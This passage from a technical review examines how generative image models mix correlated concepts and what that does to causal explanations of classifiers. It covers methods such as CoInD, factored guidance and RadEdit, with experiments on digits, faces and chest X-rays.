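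The entanglement measure uses decision trees trained to predict each feature from the code, and is based on how much each prediction relies on each number in the code. The score for two features is the highest level of reliance at which shared numbers still link them. A higher score means the features are harder to separate.

| Correlated features | $\sigma = 0.2$ | $\sigma = 0.4$ | $\sigma = 0.7$ | No correlation | Typical uncorrelated pair |
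|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object size and viewing angle | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.08–0.09 |
| Orientation and horizontal position | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Two movements of a robot arm | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.15–0.16 |

The score rises with the correlation in every row, but by a large amount only for size and viewing angle. In those models, one number in the code typically increased size and angle together, and another moved them slightly in opposite directions. The usual overall disentanglement scores showed no clear trend, probably in part because they average over many features that the models separated well.

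### Why a good fit requires mixing

Proposition 1 in the same paper explains why fitting the data better doesn't solve the problem. It applies to models that draw each code number independently, as these autoencoders do. The proof assumes that the model turns features into pictures perfectly, so it can go wrong only in how often it produces each combination of features. Its distance from the true distribution of pictures then reduces to a distance between distributions of features:

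$$D_{\text{KL}}\big(p^*(x)\,\|\,p_\theta(x)\big) = D_{\text{KL}}\big(p^*(c)\,\|\,p_\theta(c)\big).$$

Here $x$ is a picture, $c$ is its list of features, $p^*$ is the true distribution, and $p_\theta$ is the model's. The distance is zero only if the two distributions are the same.

A model with independent code numbers can fit correlated data perfectly only if its code is entangled, meaning that one code number affects several features. If each number controlled only one feature, the generated features would be independent, so they couldn't match the data exactly. An entangled code can match it because it can turn independent numbers into correlated features.

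For example, let size and angle both follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let their correlation be 0.8. A generator can draw two independent numbers from the same bell curve and compute

$$\text{size} = 0.95\,z_1 + 0.32\,z_2, \qquad \text{angle} = 0.95\,z_1 - 0.32\,z_2.$$

A generator in which $z_1$ changes both size and angle reproduces the correlation, but a user who raises $z_1$ to make the object larger also turns it. A generator with a separate number for each feature would produce too many large objects at small angles, and even the best such generator would lose about 0.7 bits of fit per picture. This loss is small enough that a penalty for entanglement can sometimes outweigh it. In the experiments, the penalties separated the features when the correlation was weak but not when it was strong.

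The proposition doesn't cover a generator with labels for both features, because whoever chooses the labels then decides how often each combination appears. It is still relevant to everything the labels leave out. For example, in the autoencoder that Goyal and colleagues used, pose and background have no labels and must share the latent code.

Entangled models could still draw the unusual combinations. Träuble and colleagues gave one of them pictures of large objects at small angles, which could not have appeared in its training data, and it reproduced them. The model had learned to vary size and angle independently, but no single number in its latent code controlled either one.

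### Repairing the code with labels or pairs

This suggests that a little extra information might be enough to separate the features, and the researchers tried two kinds. First, they labelled a few pictures after training and used the labels to find the two code numbers that carried the correlated features. They then fitted a linear regression from those numbers to the true features and replaced the numbers with the regression's predictions. With 100 labelled pictures, less than 0.02% of the collection, the score for size and angle fell from 0.38 to 0.17, and with 10,000 it fell only slightly further, to 0.15.

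The linear repair fails when the two features are spread over more than two code numbers, or when a feature such as colour has no natural order. A small neural network with 1,000 labels did better in such cases, lowering the score for colour and size from 0.30 to 0.16, but the score for colour and angle only from 0.25 to 0.20. The repair also does not change the decoder, so to generate an object of a chosen size and angle, a program would have to run the regression backward and decode the resulting numbers.

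The other repair trains the model on pairs of pictures that differ in one feature, without labeling which one. The model encodes both pictures as numbers, treats the number that differs most as the one for the changed feature, and averages the others across the pair. The researchers kept the correlation in these pairs, so when size changed at a fixed angle, it usually changed very little. Even so, the models often reached a perfect disentanglement score at every strength of correlation. Another 1,020 models, trained on pairs in which one picture came from an intervention, gave similar results.

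A pair of pictures shows that size can change while the angle stays the same, which no collection of single pictures shows. But researchers lack pairs of street photographs or faces that differ in only one concept. Träuble and colleagues suggest using neighbouring frames of a video. That could work for a moving robot arm, but no video shows the same person with a different sex or ethnicity.

### Requesting two concepts separately

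Gaudi, Sreekumar and Boddeti (2025) found in *CoInD* that diffusion models with labels can also mix concepts. They trained models on three versions of a dataset of handwritten digits in ten colours. In the first, all 100 combinations of digit and colour are equally common. In the second, each digit has two preferred colours, each used in about 25% of its pictures, and the other eight are used in about 6% each. In the third, the digits appear only in their preferred colours, so the data contain 19 of the 100 combinations.

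During training, the program drops each label in 20% of cases. The network therefore learns to generate pictures for a digit alone, a colour alone, both or neither. One can request a blue 4 by giving both labels at once, or by combining the noise estimates for each label alone:

$$\hat\varepsilon = \varepsilon(x_t, 4) + \varepsilon(x_t, \text{blue}) - \varepsilon(x_t, \text{none}).$$

A separate classifier then checked whether each picture had the right digit and colour. CoInD is the researchers' own training method.

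| Training data | Both labels at once, standard model | Labels combined, standard model | Labels combined, CoInD |
|---|---|---|---|
| All combinations, equally often | 99.98% | 98.15% | 99.99% |
| All combinations, unequally often | 99.98% | 86.10% | 99.95% |
| 19 of 100 combinations | 33.14% | 7.40% | 52.38% |

For the bottom row, the researchers requested only combinations that were missing from the training data.

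The standard model scored perfectly with both labels on unequal data, which is encouraging for measuring concept effects. Correlation alone did little harm as long as every combination appeared and the request specified every concept. Requests with a single label cause problems. A well-fitted model asked for a 4 draws 4s with the colour distribution they had in the training data, and this same conditional distribution makes Dec-CaCE converge to ConExp. When 4s never appear in blue, the model for "4" produces no blue pictures and the model for "blue" produces no 4s, so combining them gives poor results.

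### What CoInD adds to training

The rule for combining labels requires the digit and the colour to be independent given the picture, meaning that once you have the picture, knowing the digit tells you nothing more about the colour. This is true of a clear picture, which shows both, but not when noise has blurred the digit and the training data link digits to colours, because the colour is then a clue to the digit.

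Gaudi and colleagues measure this failure by using the diffusion model as a classifier. They add noise to a picture and see how well the model estimates that noise with each possible label. Labels that give smaller errors get higher probabilities. They do this for digits and colours together and for each separately, then compare the joint probabilities with the product of the separate ones using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are the same. It was 0.16, 0.30 and 2.75 for the standard models trained on the three versions of the data. The divergence can't exceed 1 when measured in bits, so these figures must be on another scale and are useful only for comparison with one another.

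CoInD adds a penalty for breaking the condition to the usual training objective:

$$L = \|\varepsilon - \varepsilon(x_t, i, j)\|^2 + \lambda\,\|\varepsilon(x_t, i, j) - \varepsilon(x_t, i) - \varepsilon(x_t, j) + \varepsilon(x_t, \text{none})\|^2.$$

The left-hand term rewards a correct noise estimate when the model is given both labels, $i$ and $j$. The right-hand term is zero when that estimate equals the combination of the single-label estimates, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this term. If $\lambda$ is too large, the model satisfies the condition by ignoring the labels altogether. With more than two concepts, the program picks two at random for each picture.

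The penalty also tells the model something about missing combinations. The paper gives an example in which each combination of two concepts is a cluster of points around one corner of a square. The training data contain the clusters at $(-1,-1)$, $(1,-1)$ and $(-1,1)$. The condition then fixes the centre of the fourth as

$$(1,-1) + (-1,1) - (-1,-1) = (1,1).$$

Combining an ordinary model's labels produces a spurious cluster between two of the known clusters. CoInD's results are less exact for images. It drew some of the coloured digits missing from its training data correctly more than 90% of the time, and others almost never.

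Another test comes closest to measuring leakage as it would affect an explanation. Each model generated 4s with no colour specified, and the variety of their colours was measured in bits, with a maximum of 3.32 for ten equally common colours. The standard model trained on the unequal data scored 1.71 and CoInD scored 2.63. The training data score about 3.0, so the standard model had made the correlation much stronger than it was in the data. CoInD removed most of that increase, but its 4s still varied less in colour than those in the training data.

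### Mixed results on faces

The improvement was also large for computer-made scenes with six labelled concepts, even though many combinations of those concepts were missing. The share of correct pictures generated from combined labels rose from 52% to 91%. The full collection of scenes has a picture of every combination, so the researchers could also compare the generated pictures with the correct ones pixel by pixel. That match improved too.

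Celebrity portraits were harder. Gaudi and colleagues removed all smiling men from the training data and then tried to generate them. With both labels at once, CoInD produced a smiling man in 8.6% of pictures, compared with 2.5% for the standard model. With combined labels, CoInD managed 8.8%, below the standard model's 10.6% and far below the 24.2% from a method that trains a separate network for each concept. CoInD's pictures were closer to real portraits of smiling men on a standard measure of realism. Gaudi and colleagues say that CoInD outperforms the alternatives on these faces, but with combined labels it did so only on realism.

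Pictures generated with CoInD show less leakage. When researchers increased the smile on a man's face, the standard model also added long hair and earrings, because every smiling face in its training data belonged to a woman. CoInD widened the smile without these changes. The improvement was similar when they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion, a large text-to-image model, on the same portraits, with the share of smiling men from combined prompts rising from 14% to 49%. This is a weaker test of missing combinations, because Stable Diffusion had almost certainly already been trained on pictures of smiling men.

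A companion paper, *Compositional World Knowledge Leads to High Utility Synthetic Data* (Gaudi, Sreekumar and Boddeti, 2025), reports a clearer success. Its training data left out blonde women instead. The standard model matched the requested hair and gender in 41% of pictures and sometimes gave the women beards. CoInD reached 85%, not far from the 97% of a standard model trained on all combinations. Size may explain the difference between the two experiments, since the *CoInD* paper suggests that a smile is hard to control because it takes up so little of the picture.

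The researchers also trained a classifier for blonde hair on the generated pictures. When the pictures came from CoInD instead of the standard model, accuracy on the worst-performing group rose from 55.8% to 80.7%, while overall accuracy fell from 90.0% to 84.1%. This is evidence that CoInD's pictures are better training material, but nobody used them to measure the effect of a concept on an existing classifier.

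Using CoInD for that purpose requires a label for every concept that might leak. A generator trained with only a "bicycle" label would keep adding cars. The concepts must also be independent in the world and correlated only because of how the data were collected. Gaudi and colleagues explicitly exclude concepts that affect one another. If age turns hair grey, a generator trained this way will age a face without greying its hair, so it can be used to estimate the direct effect of age but not the total effect.

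### Independence for correlated features

When two features are correlated, a training method that forces their codes to be independent destroys information about at least one of them. *Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts* (Funke, Vicol and colleagues, 2021) proves this for codes trained with full labels. For example, if height and foot length are correlated, accurate codes for them must be correlated too.

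They propose a weaker requirement. Among people of the same height, the code for height should carry no information about the code for foot length, and the same should hold among people with the same foot length. The codes may still share information that follows from the correlation between the features themselves, but no more than that. For example, the height code may not be based partly on the feet.

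The simplest example has two features with a correlation of 0.8 and a noisy measurement of each, $x_1$ and $x_2$. Each feature is estimated in three ways, and the estimates are then tested on data where the two features are uncorrelated.

| Method | Estimate of feature 1 | Variation explained, correlated data | Variation explained, uncorrelated data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | $0.81x_1 + 0.14x_2$ | 91.9% | 87.6% |
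| Codes forced to be independent | $1.07x_1 - 0.46x_2$ | 69.8% | 65.0% |
| Codes independent given either feature | $x_1$ | 90.9% | 90.9% |

Ordinary regression also uses the other measurement to make its prediction, which helps only while the correlation holds. Forcing independence overcorrects for the other measurement. Only the conditional rule recovers the process that generated the data, though it does one percentage point worse on correlated data.

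For pictures, Funke and colleagues enforce the rule by exchanging parts of the codes between images that share a label. They train a second network to recognise the exchanged codes, while the encoder learns to make them unrecognisable. On portraits in which most men smile and most women don't, an ordinary classifier failed to recognise non-smiling men in 49% of cases, and one trained with the rule failed in 25%.

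These results come from encoders and classifiers, so they don't show that a generator would leak less. The researchers avoided autoencoders like those of Goyal and colleagues. The training objective of those autoencoders pushes all the numbers in the code toward independence, which would work against the rule. The method also needs labels, and the user has to decide beforehand which correlations to discard.

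### Building shape, texture and background apart

Labels for texture or background are hard to come by. Sauer and Geiger (2021), in *Counterfactual Generative Networks*, get around this by building the separation into the generator. One network produces a mask $m$ with the shape of the object, another a texture $f$, and a third a background $b$. A fixed formula puts them together, pixel by pixel:

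$$x = m \odot f + (1 - m) \odot b.$$

Where the mask is 1, the picture shows the texture, and where it is 0, it shows the background. All three networks receive the same class label during training. Afterwards, the user can give each network a different label, for example to generate an ostrich with the texture of a strawberry on an underwater background.

The formula alone doesn't stop one network from drawing the whole picture, so each network has its own training penalty. For natural images, the texture network has to match small patches taken from inside the object, and the background network has to produce pictures in which a separate program finds no prominent object. Removing either penalty made the mask collapse, and the parts were no longer separate.

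The generated pictures were tested by training digit classifiers on them. In the original data, colour or texture predicted the digit at least 90% of the time, but in the test data only the shape predicted it.

| Training pictures | Coloured digits | Digits and backgrounds both coloured | Digits and backgrounds with natural textures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original only | 35.9% | 10.3% | 10.1% |
| Original and ordinary generated pictures | 40.7% | 10.8% | 10.4% |
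| Original and separately built pictures | 95.1% | 89.0% | 85.7% |

Guessing would give 10%. Pictures from the ordinary generator hardly helped, as one would expect if it had copied the correlation.

On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, extra training on the separately built pictures made a classifier less dependent on backgrounds. Its accuracy had dropped by 7.3 points when objects were placed on random backgrounds instead of ones typical of their class, and the extra training reduced that drop to 3.3 points. But the pictures were less realistic than those from the original generator, scoring 130 against 203 on a common measure of quality. In some, part of a dog's snout remained on the background. If such pictures were used to explain a classifier, it might respond to the flaws.

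The method suits a researcher who wants to know how much a classifier relies on the background. It can't separate cars from bicycles in a street scene, because the formula allows for only one object in front of one background and a street has many objects. Sauer and Geiger acknowledge this limit and note that medical images often have no clear foreground. The method also couldn't separate hair colour from makeup, because both would belong to the texture of a face.

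### Changing the weights of the training pictures

A researcher who has labels can also reweight the training pictures without changing the generator's design. Sakurai and Yamanishi do this when they fine-tune an existing diffusion model. They weight each picture by the overall frequency of its main label divided by the frequency of that label among pictures with the same other attributes. For the digits with preferred colours, the weights are about 0.4 for the preferred combinations and 1.6 for the others.

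The fine-tuned model then learns to predict

$$\tilde\varepsilon = \varepsilon_{\text{base}} + \eta\,w\,(\varepsilon - \varepsilon_{\text{base}}),$$

where $\varepsilon_{\text{base}}$ is the existing model's noise estimate, $\varepsilon$ is the noise that the program really added, $w$ is the weight and $\eta$ is a step size. On average, this moves the estimate a fraction $\eta w$ of the way from the old answer to the right one. With $\eta = 0.5$, it corrects 80% of the error for the rare combinations and 20% for the common ones. Sakurai and Yamanishi prove that the average error on balanced data can't increase if $\eta w$ stays below 2 for every picture, even when the weights are inaccurate. The proof assumes unlimited data and perfect fine-tuning.

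In tests on synthetic data, a fine-tuned model predicted the noise about as well as a new model trained for the balanced distribution. The tests on real data used law school records and online comments, so the effect on photographs is an open question. Reweighting also can't supply the 81 missing combinations of digit and colour. CoInD does better on these combinations because it adds an assumption about how concepts combine.

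*Diffusing DeBias* (2025) instead exploits the correlation that a generator copies from its training data. It trains a conditional diffusion model on biased data, generates more pictures with the same bias, and uses them to help debias a classifier.

### From single digits to several objects

In small synthetic collections, the researcher can change the correlation and nothing else, so any increase in leakage must come from the correlation. The researcher may also have a correct image of a combination missing from the training data to compare with the generator's output. These experiments give strong evidence that correlated data cause leakage, but the rates don't carry over to photographs. CoInD, for example, used the same method for both and produced near-perfect digits but rarely produced smiling men. Synthetic collections also leave out the hardest part of the problem, because their makers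 know and label every feature that matters.

Even on simple pictures, the results depend on details of training. *Concept-TRAK* (2025) describes a diffusion model for coloured shapes that drew combinations absent from its training data with 99% accuracy, while the standard model for coloured digits reached 33% with both labels. The researchers stopped training when the shape model reached 99%, so the figure shows only that such accuracy is possible. They also found that randomly dropping labels during training, as classifier-free guidance requires, severely harmed the model's ability to draw new combinations. Labels were also dropped when training the digit models, which may partly explain their lower accuracy, although the two experiments differed in other ways too.

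Portraits allow only a limited test of missing combinations. *Test-Time Compositional Generalization in Diffusion Models via Concept Discovery* (2026) uses 14 yes-or-no attributes of celebrity faces, which could form 16,384 combinations. The experiment covers 74 of these, all found in the photographs, and uses 51 for training and holds out 23.

Bicycles and cars raise a further difficulty because they are separate objects in one scene. *When Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generate Multiple Objects?* (Jeong, Uselis and colleagues, 2026) points out that most controlled studies of new combinations use a single object. The researchers rendered scenes with up to ten spheres and cubes, and varied their colours, number and positions separately. Diffusion models trained on these scenes learned each concept reliably when the training set was large enough, but they drew missing combinations less well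 as more combinations were left out of training. New pairings of objects and colours were the easiest, followed by colours with numbers, then colours with positions. The decline also appeared in more realistic scenes that tested which objects occur together.

With few training pictures, crowded scenes did more harm than an uneven supply of examples. This is not a reason to worry less about biased data in general, because the unevenness was only that some colours, numbers or positions were rarer than others. In the test with coloured pairs, for example, some sphere colours were rare, but no sphere colour tended to appear with a particular cube colour. Concepts can also be correlated without being rare, as when a street collection has plenty of cars and bicycles but almost never shows one without the other.

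## Generators trained on real photographs and medical scans

Nobody chooses which concepts occur together in a collection of real photographs, and usually only some of the concepts are labelled. Parafita and Vitrià (2019) warned early on, in *Explaining Visual Models by Causal Attribution*, that this can affect explanations. A generator asked to add a moustache to a woman's portrait may fail to draw one, or it may remove features associated with women so that the moustache fits.

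They blamed adversarial training, in which a second network penalises any picture that looks unrealistic. Celebrity portraits include almost no women with moustaches, so that network penalises a correct picture of one but accepts a picture of a man with a moustache. The measured effect of a moustache then includes the effect of looking male, as in the moustache example from Kocaoglu and colleagues.

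AttGAN, one of the face editors they examined, did give women moustaches, but its pictures got worse as more attributes changed at once. This is a problem for measuring a total effect, because changing one concept can mean changing several others that depend on it.

Parafita and Vitrià concluded that a generator used for explanations must be able to draw any combination of attributes an intervention could produce, however rare it is in photographs. It should preserve only what the causal graph leaves out, since anything in the graph may have to change. They also wanted to keep some pressure toward realism, even though it had caused the problem with moustaches, because otherwise a generator can pass a label check with an unrealistic picture.

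The researchers knew of no generator that met these requirements, so they tested their explanation method on 480,000 computer-made pictures of simple shapes, covering every combination of six features. They looked up each edited picture in this collection instead of generating it, which isn't possible with photographs because no such collection exists. For one picture that the classifier had got wrong, changing the floor colour was the only single change that corrected its answer.

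### Attribute amplification

Guidance causes a further problem in diffusion models. Users often increase the guidance strength because an edit at normal strength can be too faint. But ordinary guidance applies one strength to the whole request, including the labels that should stay the same. For example, a request to turn a woman's chest X-ray into a man's might consist of "male", the patient's race and "fluid around the lungs". Strong guidance makes all three more obvious.

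At strength $\omega$, guidance favours pictures according to

$$p_\omega(x \mid c) \propto p(x)\,p(c \mid x)^{\omega},$$

where $c$ is the list of labels and $p(c \mid x)$ is the probability of those labels given the picture $x$. Suppose two X-rays are equally common and show the requested sex equally clearly, but the probability of fluid is 0.9 given one of them and 0.6 given the other. At normal strength, the model prefers the clearer one by 1.5 to 1. At strength 3, it prefers it by about 3.4 to 1, although nobody asked for a change in the fluid.

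Tian Xia and colleagues called this attribute amplification in 2024, when they found it in autoencoders. It came from extra training in which other networks checked whether a generated picture matched its labels, which rewards a generator for exaggerating every labelled attribute. *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance*, by some of the same researchers, shows that guidance alone can have this effect in a diffusion model, and proposes to remedy it by setting the guidance strength separately for different labels.

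The researchers edited the sex in 1,500 chest X-rays and used AUC to measure how well classifiers could detect each label in the edited images. AUC is the chance that a classifier scores a random image that should have the label higher than a random image that shouldn't, so 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect.

| Guidance when changing sex | Sex | Race | Fluid around the lungs |
|---|---|---|---|
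| Ordinary, strength 1 | 92.4% | 75.6% | 88.8% |
| Ordinary, strength 3 | 99.9% | 92.9% | 99.5% |
| Separate strengths, 3 for sex and 1.2 for the rest | 100.0% | 74.5% | 89.4% |

Ordinary guidance at strength 3 raised the figure for fluid by 10.7 points, while separate strengths raised it by only 0.6. The paper's comparison with other methods presents these numbers as averages over the labels that should have stayed fixed, but its detailed results show that they are for fluid alone. The figure for race rose by 17.3 points with ordinary guidance and fell by 1.1 with separate strengths, so the averages would be 14.0 and −0.25. Two versions of an autoencoder, including the one that Xia and colleagues designed to reduce amplification, raised the figure by 9.0 and 5.7 points.

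Amplification is a form of leakage that can occur without correlated data. In a collection of mammograms, breast density had a correlation of only −0.04 with the presence of round skin markers. But changing the density at strength 3 raised the AUC for markers from 92.9% to 98.2%, and in one example extra markers appeared. With separate strengths, the AUC was 91.6%.

A higher AUC for a fixed label means that the pictures exaggerate existing differences, so sick patients look sicker and healthy ones look healthier. Suppose a classifier for fluid does not use the patient's sex. It gives a woman with fluid a score of 0.80, and the generator's male version of her scan gets 0.95 because the fluid is now more obvious. EncDec-CaCE, which compares the original with the edited picture, would attribute the increase of 0.15 to being male. For a woman without fluid, the score might fall from 0.20 to 0.05,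 giving an apparent effect of −0.15. These errors cancel in the average if half the women have fluid. If only a fifth do, the average error is −0.09.

Comparing two generated pictures avoids much of this, as it does with the errors from blurring. Dash, Balasubramanian and Sharma (2020) make this kind of comparison in *Evaluating and Mitigating Bias in Image Classifiers* to check a classifier for unfairness. Their program encodes a photograph and decodes it twice, once with the original attributes and once with the attributes that a causal model gives after the intervention. If the generator used strong guidance for both versions, the fluid would be equally exaggerated in both, and the difference between the scores would be close to 0. Exaggeration could still hide a real effect, because a score already near 1 has little room to rise.

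### Separate strengths for separate labels

Factored guidance sorts the labels into groups, usually two. One group contains the label that the user changes and any labels that it affects, and the other contains the labels that should stay fixed. At each step, the network estimates the noise with no labels, with only the changing group and with only the fixed group. The program combines these estimates as

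$$\hat\varepsilon = \varepsilon_{\text{none}} + \omega_{\text{change}}\,(\varepsilon_{\text{change}} - \varepsilon_{\text{none}}) + \omega_{\text{fixed}}\,(\varepsilon_{\text{fixed}} - \varepsilon_{\text{none}}).$$

The user can set $\omega_{\text{change}}$ to 3 and leave $\omega_{\text{fixed}}$ near 1. This works with an already trained diffusion model, as long as the labels enter it separately. Each step takes three runs of the network instead of two, and each further group adds another run.

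On celebrity portraits, adding a smile with ordinary guidance at strength 3 also made one subject look older and gave her glasses. Across the portraits, ordinary guidance raised the AUC for sex by 3.0 points. The diffusion method of Rasal and colleagues, which adds an encoder to preserve the person's identity, raised the AUC by the same amount, so preserving identity didn't prevent amplification. Factored guidance lowered the AUC by 1.5 points and made the smile slightly clearer than either of the other methods did.

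The method assumes that the user knows which labels belong in which group, which requires a causal graph or something close to one. It also assumes that the groups are independent given the noisy picture. Gaudi and colleagues found that ordinary diffusion models violate this assumption when the labels are correlated in the training data, and the results for age show what can happen then.

In these portraits, the labels "young" and "male" have a correlation of −0.33. The researchers attributed this to how the portraits were collected and treated the labels as independent. When they changed age at strength 3 and used strength 1.2 for the fixed labels, the AUC for sex fell from 95.7% to 90.0%, probably because the network estimates the "old" direction with the label for sex left blank. Old people in the collection are more often men, so a strong push toward "old" is also a push toward "male",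 and the weaker push from the fixed labels doesn't fully offset it. Ordinary guidance has less of this problem because the network receives age and sex together. Factored guidance therefore removes the amplification but can bring back a correlation that the extra label had helped to remove.

Raising the strength for the fixed labels partly helps. With age at strength 2.5, the AUC for sex fell by 9.8 points when the fixed labels had a strength of 1.0. At a strength of 1.5, it rose by only 0.7 points, but the AUC for smiling rose by 4.9. The paper advises putting strongly related labels in the same group, but grouping age and sex would apply the same strength to the label that should change and the one that shouldn't.

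All these changes are relative to the same diffusion model at strength 1, so they exclude any leakage already present without extra guidance. After age edits at strength 1, the AUC for sex was 95.7%, compared with 99.2% when the researchers first tested the classifier. Lower picture quality may explain some of the gap, but these edits may also have made men and women harder to tell apart. A change of 0 under factored guidance would therefore not show that the edit left sex unchanged.

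### Explaining a classifier with a learned generator

In December 2025, Bjøru and colleagues published a framework that uses the generator StarGAN to produce explanations. Each explanation gives the probability that changing a concept would change the classifier's answer, for example from "young" to "old".

They applied this to 1,505 people whom the classifier had called young and who didn't have grey hair. Giving them grey hair changed the classification for 31.8%, while adding glasses changed it for only 0.2% of the people who weren't wearing any. Grey hair changed the classification for 58.0% of the men and 18.1% of the women. Taken at face value, these results suggest that the classifier relies more on grey hair when classifying men than when classifying women.

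The difference could also come from the generator. In the researchers' causal model, which they fitted to the labels, about 23% of men and 8% of women who aren't young have grey hair, compared with about 0.4% of young men and 0.1% of young women. StarGAN therefore learned what grey hair looks like almost entirely from older faces. If it adds a few wrinkles along with the grey, and does so more for men, both the overall effect and the gap between the sexes will be too large.

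StarGAN's training discourages this error because age and grey hair have separate labels, but it does so only for the labels in the request. CelebA has 40 labels, and Bjøru and colleagues used only a few that were strongly correlated with the one they wanted to explain. They assumed that everything else in the picture was independent of those few.

They acknowledge that this could hide the behaviour that an explanation should reveal. If the classifier relies on an unlabelled concept, a generator trained on the same portraits may change that concept along with a labelled one, and the explanation then identifies the wrong concept. An expert-corrected causal model doesn't help, because it doesn't include the unlabelled concept.

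Training the generator on different photographs from the classifier's might help, though two collections of celebrity portraits are likely to share many correlations. In *Explaining Image Classifiers Using Contrastive Counterfactuals in Generative Latent Spaces*, Alipour, Lahiri and colleagues (2022) use an existing generator that need not have been trained on the classifier's data. They train a small network to find the change in the latent code that produces a requested change in the picture. In their examples, other attributes changed along with the requested one.

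Alipour and colleagues see this as a strength because they think it shows that the method produces more realistic pictures and accounts for confounding between attributes. Realism has some value, since a classifier may respond strangely to a face unlike any it has seen, and we may learn little from its response about how it classifies ordinary people. But realism is a poor guide to causation, because the most realistic way to make a woman bald may be to turn her into a man. The method models the distribution of latent codes given the attributes, and selecting pictures that already have those attributes gives the same distribution. Unless something else separates causes from correlations, the result is again the conditional difference, ConExp.

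### Text instructions and chest drains

Most people now control image generators with text. Researchers use text to stress-test classifiers by changing test images to find out when the classifier fails. In LANCE, a method by Prabhu and colleagues, a language model rewrites an image's caption and a diffusion model edits the image to match.

Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and colleagues (2023) explain in *RadEdit* why this is risky for medical images. A patient with a collapsed lung often has a chest drain, a tube that lets the trapped air escape, so a classifier can learn to recognise the drain instead of the disease. To test for this, one can edit the collapsed lung out of the image and leave the drain in place. If the classifier still reports a collapsed lung, it was relying on the drain.

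But the diffusion model also learned from X-rays in which collapsed lungs and drains occur together. When the researchers used LANCE's approach with their own X-ray model, asking it to remove a disease could also remove medical devices from the image. They had trained this model on several X-ray collections, so combining sources hadn't removed the correlation.

Suppose the classifier's score for a collapsed lung is

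$$f = 0.10 + 0.15\,\text{collapse} + 0.60\,\text{drain},$$

and it reports the disease when the score is above 0.5. An X-ray with both features scores 0.85. Removing only the collapse brings the score down to 0.70, which is a false alarm and exposes the flaw. Removing the drain as well brings it down to 0.10, so the classifier gives the right answer and passes the test. If the editor removes the drain in 80% of cases, the average change is −0.63 instead of −0.15, and a researcher would conclude that the classifier recognises the disease well.

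### Editing part of an image

RadEdit uses two masks, which are maps of the pixels to which a rule applies. The edit mask covers the area that should change, such as the collapsed lung. The keep mask covers what must not change, such as the drain. The program starts with a noisy version of the original X-ray and removes the noise in steps. At each step it combines the noise estimates with and without the text instruction:

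$$\hat\varepsilon = m_{\text{edit}} \odot \varepsilon_{\text{guided}} + (1 - m_{\text{edit}}) \odot \varepsilon_{\text{none}}.$$

RadEdit applies the text only inside the edit mask, so it separates guidance strengths by location, whereas factored guidance separates them by label. The researchers can use a strength of 15 inside the mask, enough to remove the disease completely, without pushing the rest of the picture in the same direction.

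The program then restores the protected area from the original:

$$x_{t-1} \leftarrow m_{\text{keep}} \odot x^{\text{orig}}_{t-1} + (1 - m_{\text{keep}}) \odot x_{t-1},$$

where $x^{\text{orig}}_{t-1}$ is the original X-ray with the amount of noise that belongs to that step. Areas outside both masks can still change, so that the edited part blends in with its surroundings. DiffEdit, an earlier method with a single mask, leaves everything outside the mask as it was and can produce a visible seam at the border. It also finds the mask automatically, and because its diffusion model has learned the correlation, the mask may include the chest drain.

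The keep mask is necessary even though the text doesn't act outside the edit mask. Without any instruction, a diffusion model has still learned which things appear together. Drains are less typical in pictures of healthy lungs, so once the lung looks healthy, the model could remove the drain to make the picture consistent.

With these masks, Pérez-García and colleagues found that a classifier still reported a collapsed lung after they had edited it out, because the classifier was detecting the drain. They also tested a COVID-19 classifier whose positive and negative X-rays came from different hospitals. It still reported COVID-19 after they had removed the signs of the disease but kept the marks that identified the hospital. When they added abnormalities to healthy lungs, a program for outlining the lungs drew the outline in the wrong place. This last test uses the original outline as the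 correct answer, so it works only if the edit doesn't move the lungs' borders, as LANCE's approach did.

Masks work when the correlated features are in different places, which Pérez-García and colleagues state as an assumption. If a drain passes through the collapsed part of the lung, the same pixels would belong to both masks. The program applies the keep mask last, so it would preserve the drain and any signs of disease around it. Age and sex both affect the whole X-ray, so masks can't separate them. Hair colour and wrinkles affect different parts of a face, but both depend on age, so making a person look older would mean changing both parts.

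A mask also protects only the features it covers, so the researcher has to know that drains are a likely confounder and mark them in each image. Similarly, a labelled generator needs a label for every concept that might leak. Automatic marking is less reliable for small or complicated features, such as a collapsed lung.

### Beards on women

*Causal-Adapter* combines labels, a causal graph and an existing text-to-image model, Stable Diffusion, which stays unchanged. Small functions calculate each attribute from its causes in the graph, and the results go into the text prompt as adjustable words, one for each attribute. A second network, about half the size of Stable Diffusion, takes the attributes as input and corrects the image as it forms. During training, a penalty pushes the representations of different words apart so that "beard", for example, doesn't also come to mean "male".

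An experiment with computer-made pictures of a pendulum, a light and the pendulum's shadow shows why the method needs a known causal graph. When the program used no graph, moving the light also moved the pendulum. The error in the pendulum's angle was 0.183, compared with 0.035 when the program used the correct graph. The researchers attributed this to correlations in the training data. The request itself may also have contributed, because without a graph the program specifies a new light position but the old shadow, which is impossible unless the pendulum moves. A graph with a wrong arrow kept the pendulum error low, at 0.040, but roughly doubled the error in the shadow's length after the light moved, from 0.051 to 0.104.

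On brain scans, the edits were about as accurate as those of the best earlier method and looked far more realistic. The error in ventricular volume (the size of the fluid-filled spaces in the brain) after an edit was 0.03, compared with 0.04 for the earlier method.

On faces, a simple version of the adapter gave women male facial features when it added a beard, which is the problem that Parafita and Vitrià raised. With the penalty and the attributes in the prompt, it produced a woman with a beard in the paper's example. But over the whole test set, a classifier often misjudged the person's sex after a beard edit. The score for sex was 74.5 out of 100, compared with 99.4 for a hierarchical autoencoder. The autoencoder was worse at changing the beard itself, scoring 44.1 against 52.1, and an editor that leaves faces nearly unchanged will also preserve their sex.

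The researchers also compared their method with Google's Nano Banana 2, Alibaba's Qwen-Image-Edit and Black Forest Labs' Flux.1-Kontext-Dev, three recent image editors that follow written instructions. The table gives the share of portraits in which a classifier found the intended beard, sex and age after a beard edit.

| Editor | Beard as requested | Sex unchanged | Age unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
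| *Causal-Adapter* | 80% | 48% | 98% |
| Nano Banana 2 | 86% | 50% | 92% |
| Qwen-Image-Edit | 92% | 36% | 84% |
| Flux.1-Kontext-Dev | 88% | 44% | 78% |

All four usually changed the beard as requested, but a classifier then assigned the original sex to at most about half of the portraits. Every percentage is an even number, as it would be with 50 portraits, so the sample was probably small.

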